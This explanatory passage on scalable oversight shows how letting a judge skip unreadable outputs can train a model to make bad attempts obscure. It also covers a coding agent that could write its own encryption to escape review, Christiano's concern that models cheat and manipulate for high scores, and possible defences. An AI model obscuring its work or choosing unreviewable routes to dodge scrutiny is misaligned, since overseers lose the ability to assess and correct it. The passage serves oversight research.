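Declining to grade can also teach a model to make its poor attempts unreadable, because an ungraded output counts as average. Suppose the average grade is 0.6 and an attempt would get 0.3 if the judge could follow it. Training makes the readable version less likely but doesn't change the probability of the unreadable one. An attempt that would get 0.9 becomes more likely only if the judge can follow it. More and more of the bad attempts therefore end up ungraded.

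This can happen even if the model doesn't plan ahead, but planning would make it worse. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarizes lectures by Christiano, who thinks current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and manipulate people to get them.

Giving every unreadable output a 0 removes the incentive to be obscure, but it brings back the problem of marking down correct arguments that are too intricate for the overseer to follow. Christiano considered rewarding the AI for explaining itself, but this doesn't fully solve the problem either. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when a good explanation would lower the grade, this reward can distort which actions the AI takes.

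A better defence is to decide which questions to decline before seeing any answers, using features the AI can't alter. All answers to a declined question then go ungraded, so the AI gains nothing by making one of them hard to follow.

An agent on a long task still chooses some of its own questions. A programming agent asked to add a login page could use a standard security library, which the reviewer can check, or write its own encryption, which the reviewer would decline to judge. If unreviewed code goes into the product anyway, the agent can escape scrutiny by writing its own encryption. If unreviewed code never goes in, the agent will learn to use the library every time, even in the rare cases where its own design would be better.
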